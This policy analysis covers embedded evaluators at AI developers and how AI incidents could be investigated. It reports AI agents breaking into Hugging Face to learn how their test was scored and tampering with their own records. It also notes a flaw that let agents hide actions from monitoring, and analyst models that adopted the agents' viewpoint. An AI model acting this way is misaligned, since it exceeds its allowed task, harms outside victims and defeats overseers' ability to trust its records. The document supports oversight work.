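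Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives technical reasons for placing evaluators inside a company. A model may do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff run it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo contends that tests of the finished model could not have caught the breach of the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has since won work of this kind, so it stood to gain from the argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

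### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. The six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

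The exception for architecture may matter more than it appears to, because a model's design affects whether people can read its reasoning and therefore how well they can monitor the model.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then state publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, without revealing what it removed.

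CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR has reached the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

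METR's previous review was done on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an agreement that let the company veto publication. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments did not change their conclusions. But readers had to rely on how Anthropic chose to use its veto, and a less favourable review might have given the company more reason to block publication.

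Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Krell is not disinterested, since his firm works in security, but JPMorgan's 65 examiners support his point about scale. METR would struggle to send many more people. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026), and more than a tenth of them are already on the Anthropic team.

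### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised access to some of the resources its researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the staff responsible. What each organisation can see depends on its assignment. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

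Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to undermine their developers, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, Apollo will receive selected models, training data, test results, flagged behaviour and records of how staff intervened in training. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

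METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will use samples of saved models, their outputs and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. The two organisations have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled its scope.

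Transluce has six weeks for its review of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks, intended for early 2027, would add information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's analysis of models during training is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

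Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the outside team and choose which employees the team meets. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to staff, and that none could read Slack, where employees message one another. thezvi adds that none of the four organisations was assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

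Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, pointed out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and expected the relationships to deepen. OpenAI also noted that evaluators may ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list. These replies are reasonable for a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept the original promise, since employees don't normally need the company's approval to talk to colleagues.

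### METR's proposal

In mid-October, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divided the assessment into three parts. An alignment assessment would analyse the developer's internal incidents and examine whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. A control assessment would examine whether AI agents inside the company could cause serious harm without being caught. The third part would measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

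METR wanted to run experiments on unreleased models with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. It intended the alignment assessment to be a broad survey. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment is narrower than that.

METR could still find something important under the narrower assignment. If training teaches a model to hide misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving, comparing versions saved at different points in one large run may reveal the change. But to learn whether the same failure occurred in other runs, or whether managers ignored it there, METR would need the incident records and interviews in its proposal.

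### Control over publication

Shortly before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. An unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more flexible. The companies' concern has some basis, since facts about a model's training can help competitors, but the same facts can also be necessary evidence about the model's risks.

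Earlier agreements favoured OpenAI heavily. When METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had escorts and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose those removals.

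The pilot produced useful results despite these limits. The researchers found, among other flaws, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so the public has to rely on the company's statement.

Apollo's agreement gives it more freedom. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

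A columnist in Financial Express proposes letting companies correct errors and identify security risks while evaluators keep control of their technical conclusions. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. That would improve on Anthropic's terms, under which the company can insist on removing material and METR can only object in public. Defining categories of removable material in advance limits the company's discretion, but someone still has to decide whether a particular sentence falls within them.

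### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees to feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The three dismissed researchers warned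 in a letter that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also cited a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not explain it. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors.

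Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Confidentiality could explain why OpenAI gave so few details, but it could also hide a weak case. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Balesni said some former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages with evaluators.

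Anthropic's rule gives staff a clearer default, since they may share anything outside the listed exceptions. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably deter someone with a complaint about a manager. Written rules on what staff may share, and protection for employees who follow them in good faith, would help at either company.

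### What work the evaluators can do

The word "embedded" describes where evaluators sit, so it does not settle whether they are auditing, inspecting or investigating. The agreements differ on that.

| Arrangement | Size and span | Subject | Closest kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Audit, with enough access for some inspections |
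| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Six people for four months | Four claims about models working covertly against OpenAI | Narrow audit |
| **METR at OpenAI** | One training run, with a second assessment under discussion | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Inspection |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Adequacy assessment of one safeguard |
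| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | A continuing collaboration | The inner workings of models during training | Technical help for OpenAI |

Apollo Research's work counts as an audit because the team compares records from several stages of development with stated claims. Its definition of a training-run assessment includes the developer's response to warning signs, so that part of the work examines people's decisions as well as a model. METR's assignment at OpenAI is closer to an inspection because it concerns one system and no particular suspicion prompted it. Transluce's work would be closer to an audit of the programme if its follow-up provided the promised information on release decisions.

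To inspect as NRC resident inspectors do, embedded evaluators would have to choose what to look at and when, without asking the company each time. They would need to see the settings on live systems and have a full list of where models run, including rented clusters. An evaluator in Larkfield's head office would not have seen the open route in March if the agreement left out the contractor's machines. Embedded evaluators would also need to return and test repairs, which METR and Redwood had not done after their pilot at OpenAI. Their urgent findings would have to go to someone with the power to halt a test or a release.

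To investigate, evaluators would need contracts that also let them open an inquiry on their own suspicion, order staff to preserve logs before anyone outside the team knew the inquiry's subject, and interview anyone in private, including people the company had not approved. Apollo's rule on conversations would be unworkable in an inquiry into misconduct, because the company would learn who was talking and could keep an employee's account out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

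A contract could grant most of these rights, but the company could decline to renew it, and no contract can give a private evaluator an examiner's power to question officers under oath. Developers also choose who evaluates them, whereas nuclear plants and banks have to accept the people their regulators send. At an AI company, the wish to be invited back may therefore threaten an evaluator's independence more than years of familiarity would. Rotating evaluators every seven years would do little to reduce that threat when a team's assignment lasts six weeks.

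## How should incidents and suspected breaches be investigated?

An investigator can look for the causes of an event or for the people and organisations responsible for it. At Larkfield, the fictional developer whose engineer opened a route to the internet for two days in March, investigators looking for causes would ask why the test kept failing, why one engineer could change the network without a second person's approval, and why no alarm went off. Investigators looking for who was responsible would ask whether the engineer broke a rule, and whether any manager knew about the open route and still told customers that the model could not get online. Both inquiries would need the same logs. But the engineer has good reason to speak openly only in the inquiry into causes, because a statement in the inquiry into responsibility could lead to dismissal or a court case.

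For this reason, the United States and many other countries split the work after a plane crash. One body looks for causes and remedies without assigning blame or liability. Regulators, prosecutors and courts separately decide whom to punish and who should pay.

### How the NTSB investigates a plane crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and some of the most serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, then made it a fully separate agency under a 1974 law. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules, approves aircraft designs and fines violators. If the FAA also investigated crashes, it would often be judging its own rules and approvals.

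The President appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law the President may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown challenged the dismissal in court.

An aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Even before investigators arrive, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all related records, and must keep doing so until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. It may move wreckage only for a few reasons, such as reaching injured people.

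After a major accident, the NTSB sends a team within hours. One investigator takes charge, and specialists lead groups on subjects such as engines, weather and the crew's performance. The team can enter the site, take parts away for testing, copy records, and subpoena documents and witnesses.

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, so it invites organisations whose staff or products were involved, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to lend technical experts to the groups. It calls this the party system. The FAA has a right to take part, but lawyers and insurers' representatives may not. The parties see factual evidence as the groups collect it and can propose conclusions at the end, but they have no part in the board's analysis or vote. They may not release information about the inquiry, and in 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal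 car crash in California for publishing details of it.

A manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a motive to steer the experts towards someone else's mistake. In the late 1990s, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, reviewed the party system for the NTSB, warned of this conflict of interest and recommended using more outside experts. The board has kept the system, partly because the people who built an aircraft can often explain its parts fastest.

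The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report in about a month and a final one after one to two years. In the final report, the board's members state the "probable cause", list contributing factors and make recommendations. They can't order anyone to follow the recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those it receives and give reasons if it refuses. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, although courts accept the investigators' purely factual reports.

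An accident in January 2024 shows how the parts work together. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane shortly after take-off, and the NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold it had been missing since the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Boeing could not produce a record of the work on the panel. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because the company had discussed the inquiry with reporters. A year later the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It listed the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing as a contributing factor. An investigator working for the FAA might have found it hard to criticize the agency in this way. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations, some of them connected with the accident.

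### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American equivalent for computer security was much weaker. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work the next year within the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were senior officials and private security experts who served part-time. Some of the experts worked for technology companies and had to step aside when the board examined a competitor. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

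In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board published a very critical report, which concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, but a company that expected such criticism might have refused, and the board could have done little about it.

In January 2025 the department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including this board, which was then examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The department did not need Congress's permission because Congress had never written the board into law. Democratic senators later urged the department to re-establish the board, but there is no clear sign of a successor. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) describes a working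 group, set up by President Trump, that has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. The order covers notification, but somebody would still have to investigate why an incident happened.

### The inquiries into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated the breach itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, and that METR and Redwood Research separately assessed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI asked for that assessment, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account and the outside researchers published a 91-page one.

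METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside inquiry in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The first visit, at the end of July, was meant to be the only one. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, the second time to provide fuller data after the researchers noted gaps. METR accepted no fee, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

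OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, the order of events, how the models reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were. It also excluded earlier incidents, although OpenAI has said that agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May.

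The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The later set came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check whether the later set was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the records held a little over 90% of the activity on the board. This is a practical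 way to check completeness, though it covers only that board and those dates.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. Many had test tasks that they could not complete as intended. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. Agents also researched ways to falsify their own records, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

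The tampering is a new difficulty for investigators, since an aircraft doesn't alter its own flight recorder. The researchers found no large or subtle falsification, but conceded that successful enough tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages by the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

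Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. These copies made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, such as leaving out a large part of the data for a chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One copy described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the researchers asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the act.

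METR admits that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the model, which had taken part in the breach. Using another developer's model to check some of the results would reduce that risk, provided OpenAI allowed the transcripts to be shared with it. People could also check a random sample in full, which would give at least a rough error rate.

OpenAI's own inquiry covered some of what the outsiders could not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the inquiry found warning signs had appeared weeks before the breach, and found evidence that the company's training may have inadvertently contributed. These may be the most important findings about the causes, but METR had no mandate to check them and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company's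 report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. Without such material, readers can't easily judge OpenAI's interpretation.

### METR's powers compared with the NTSB's

| Power | NTSB after a plane crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting an inquiry** | The operator must report the accident, and the NTSB needs no invitation | OpenAI invited the team |
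| **Setting the scope** | The NTSB decides and can widen it | Seven agreed questions, within dates set by OpenAI |
| **Preserving evidence** | The operator has a legal duty to preserve it | The team had no power to order it |
| **Obtaining records** | Entry to the site, copying and subpoenas | Requests that OpenAI could refuse |
| **Testing the machine** | Investigators can take parts and test them | The team could not query the main model |
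| **Hearing witnesses** | The NTSB can compel testimony | Nine researchers spoke at the team's request |
| **Company's role** | Lends experts, who work under NTSB leaders | Supplied the data and commented on drafts |
| **Publication** | The NTSB decides, within legal limits on material such as cockpit recordings | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the agreed description of the work |
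| **Remedies** | Public recommendations, some of which require a reply | OpenAI's planned repairs were outside the scope |
| **Use in lawsuits** | The law bars the board's report from suits for damages | No equivalent legal protection |

On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced a shared system, which erased the messages agents had left there. The main breach had not yet happened, and OpenAI may have had good security reasons to act quickly. But METR saw no messages from 26 June to 6 July and had to accept OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing. A preservation rule like the NTSB's, if it covered serious near misses, would have required OpenAI to copy the system before replacing it.

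The NTSB also depends on manufacturers, so reliance on OpenAI's expertise is not in itself a defect. But the NTSB decides whether Boeing may take part in an inquiry and can restrict its access if it breaks the rules, whereas OpenAI itself decided whether METR could take part and what METR could see.

METR says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgement when drafting, editing and negotiating removals, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim passages from the models' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained over 100. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants investigators to have NTSB-level access and editorial independence, imposed by law for sufficiently serious incidents if companies don't offer it.

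METR was much faster than the NTSB. It published its findings about six weeks after the breach, when other developers could still use them to check their own tests. A public investigator for AI should match that speed, perhaps by publishing the facts within weeks and its conclusions on causes later.

### Compelled evidence and the FTC's probe

To establish responsibility, investigators need evidence from people who may not want to give it. Because inspectors general can rarely send investigators into a private developer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US federal body now examining AI incidents. It enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

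The FTC publicly confirmed its probe on 30 September 2026. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it had begun earlier in the year. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae reported that by early November the agency had announced no legal action and no date for the testimony. It had also not confirmed whether it sent a similar demand to OpenAI's executives.

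The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC would ask a different question from METR, which is whether the developer deceived its customers. A company deceives customers if it makes a misleading claim that matters to their decisions, so the FTC would compare the developer's public statements about safety with the records. At Larkfield, it would focus mainly on the manager who repeated the claim about internet access, and less on the engineer's failing test.

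A company that receives such a demand can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Witnesses testify under oath and may bring a lawyer. They can refuse to answer if the answer might incriminate them, although a company has no such right.

Companies can withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. This privilege covers the communications but not the underlying facts, so Larkfield could withhold a lawyer's memo about the open route but would have to hand over the network logs. Companies sometimes hire technical investigators through a law firm, hoping to extend the privilege to the investigators' reports. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over one such report, written by a security firm about a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar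 report anyway. An AI incident law could avoid such disputes by requiring a factual account that no company may treat as privileged.

More serious consequences require more proof. The FTC can open an investigation on a suspicion. To issue a complaint, its commissioners need "reason to believe" that a company broke the law. To win a civil case, the agency must usually show that its account is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An NTSB finding of probable cause doesn't have to meet any of these standards, which is one reason to keep it out of lawsuits.

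The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must instead seek an order that would bring fines if the company later breached it. A developer could therefore run a reckless test, describe it honestly and face little from the FTC beyond restrictions on its future conduct.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that logs showed the systems were following instructions and had not acted on their own, according to Infobae. He also suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in security tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. METR's evidence on the Hugging Face breach does not fit his first statement well, because the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. But OpenAI did set them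 a hacking test with weakened safeguards, which could support a finding of negligence even if nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Commenting on the facts before FTC staff have taken testimony also gives the companies grounds to question the inquiry's fairness.

The probe also covers METR, which holds evidence about the companies' incidents, so its inclusion does not mean the FTC suspects it of wrongdoing. The agency might demand the private report from which OpenAI removed material. That would help establish responsibility, but it also means that a company that invites outside researchers may be creating evidence for its regulator. A voluntary inquiry like METR's has none of the legal protection given to an NTSB report.

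Legislators can compel evidence too. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress, and therefore their committees' subpoenas, from 3 January 2027. Congressional committees can question executives publicly under oath, but their members must also win elections, and the committees rarely have enough staff to read thousands of agent transcripts.

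### The Australian parliamentary inquiry

Australia's experience shows how a parliament can press a foreign company that it can't easily compel. On 20 August 2026, three opposition politicians who had wanted a national response to AI's moral, strategic and economic challenges welcomed a joint select committee with a broad remit over AI (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). In September, the government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website of Medicare, the national health insurance system.

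The committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An Australian committee can summon people inside the country but has no practical way to compel an executive in California to attend. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had delayed telling the government because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

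*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the delay using documents that the responsible minister released in November after a senator requested them. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator found out nine days after it was sent. The documents show failures by the government as well as by OpenAI, and an inquiry aimed only at the company could have missed the government's.

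On 12 October the committee advised the Prime Minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory standards, under which frontier companies would report incidents promptly and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The committee's final report followed in late November with 46 recommendations. Neither the government's plans nor the committee's recommendations are law yet. According to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several technology executives considered the final report a solid start, if action follows.

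Within two months of being set up, the committee extracted a public apology and support for mandatory reporting. It did not do the technical work that METR did, and its general remit left it little time for any single breach. The government separately set up a task force to investigate the breaches and is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law.

### Whistleblowers and the right to reply

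Employees often know which warning went unanswered or which record is missing, so investigators of either kind need to hear from them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies whistleblower protection as one of ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, former employees told the committee about contracts and financial incentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

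OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers makes the problem more pressing. An incident law could give employees and contractors the right to speak privately to an official investigator, and void any contract term that forbids it. The investigator would keep trade secrets confidential, so staff could report what they know without making those secrets public. Protection should also cover people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong, since few employees can see a whole incident.

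People whom investigators criticise also need a chance to respond. British public inquiries often send people the relevant criticism before publication and invite a response. This practice is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who fought government inspectors in court over their report on him. It can correct serious errors, but can also delay a report for months. A short deadline and a published reply would limit the delay.

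OpenAI had more than a right to reply, because it commented on METR's draft and METR changed emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. A public investigator could limit a company to factual corrections and published objections, as in an audit. Hugging Face, as the victim, should have the same opportunity. A party system for AI could include the victim's engineers from the start, because they hold logs that the developer's agents may not have been able to alter.

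### Proposals for AI incident regimes

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes one of the more detailed schemes, based on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a safety case covering extreme threats such as major cyberattacks. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. The company would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

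In the last phase, the agency would investigate the cause, with extensive access to the system and relevant documents. It could then require all relevant companies to improve their safety and security procedures.

The main advantage of the definition of an incident is that it covers near misses. If Larkfield's case for a new model relied on tests without internet access, the open route would be reportable even if the model never used it. But a company that makes vague claims would have fewer incidents to report, so someone would first have to check that the claims were specific enough. Ortega also limits the scheme to publicly released systems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove the Hugging Face breach, so the scheme could have missed the most important AI incident investigated so far. Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use, and the events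 of 2026 are a strong reason to require that.

His agency would also combine roles that American aviation law separates. The NTSB finds causes and recommends changes, while the FAA decides what to require. An agency with both roles could act faster on what it learned, but it would have to investigate accidents that followed from its own earlier orders. Company engineers might also speak less freely to people who could impose new rules on them.

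METR proposed a lighter system in July, after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Companies would log incidents of AI misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. The investigations would focus on what motives lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's inquiry at OpenAI covered the motives but not how training and deployment had produced them. It also didn't cover whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

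Some laws already require developers to report certain incidents, and the British committee wants a duty that covers near misses too. Someone would still have to investigate the reported incidents. Information Age reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so even a well-staffed investigator would have to choose which ones to examine. It could fully investigate any incident that caused serious harm or involved deliberate concealment, along with a few near misses picked at random. The random cases would help it notice if companies were describing serious events as minor ones.

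### Does a no-blame inquiry protect companies?

Critics of no-blame investigation can point out that it benefits the company a lot. The company appears cooperative, investigators criticise "the system", and victims can't use the conclusions in court. This objection is stronger in AI, where a few rich companies hold nearly all the evidence and an outside victim may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

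The usual reply is that another body can still prosecute or fine the company. This happens in aviation, where the FAA has proposed fines against Boeing. The law keeps the NTSB's report out of damages suits, but it does not stop victims or prosecutors from obtaining the factual evidence behind the report. If the Attorney General decides that an intentional crime may have caused an accident, the FBI takes the lead, but the NTSB can continue its own work.

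But the reply holds only if a capable second body exists. In the United States, the FTC can pursue AI companies for deceptive claims and some careless practices, but no body overseeing AI has the FAA's combination of safety rules, technical staff and fines. If the United States protected companies before creating such a body, the critics would be largely right. Australia's committee suggests a narrower protection. Companies would have to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity by their systems, and regulators could not use that information to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

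An AI law could apply the same rule to interviews while leaving logs, test records and emails open to anyone with the power to demand them. It could also withdraw the protection from anyone who destroys evidence or lies. Larkfield's engineer could then tell safety investigators about the open route without that account becoming evidence in a disciplinary case or a lawsuit. A regulator could still use the firewall log against the company, and prosecutors could use the manager's emails.

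## Should one body do all three kinds of work?

If auditors, inspectors and investigators work for one body, they can share the few people who understand frontier models and pass findings to each other quickly. Handovers between separate bodies take time and may fail. But separate bodies can more believably promise AI companies' staff that what they tell accident investigators won't lead to a fine, and they can criticise each other's mistakes.

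### Four designs

A government could create a single body with a division for each kind of work. Many inspectors general have a similar structure. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, is close to this design, since its staff inspect plants, review safety programmes, and investigate accidents and suspected wrongdoing.

Each kind of work could instead have its own body. US aviation oversight is partly divided this way, with the FAA inspecting airlines and the NTSB investigating crashes.

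Another option is to leave audits to private firms and have public officials inspect and investigate. The United States handles company accounts in roughly this way. Accounting firms audit them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigates suspected fraud.

Finally, several specialised bodies could each cover a subject, such as cybersecurity, biological weapons or consumer protection, while a coordinator assigns cases and settles overlaps. Stix's example of a coordinator is the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national data protection agencies.

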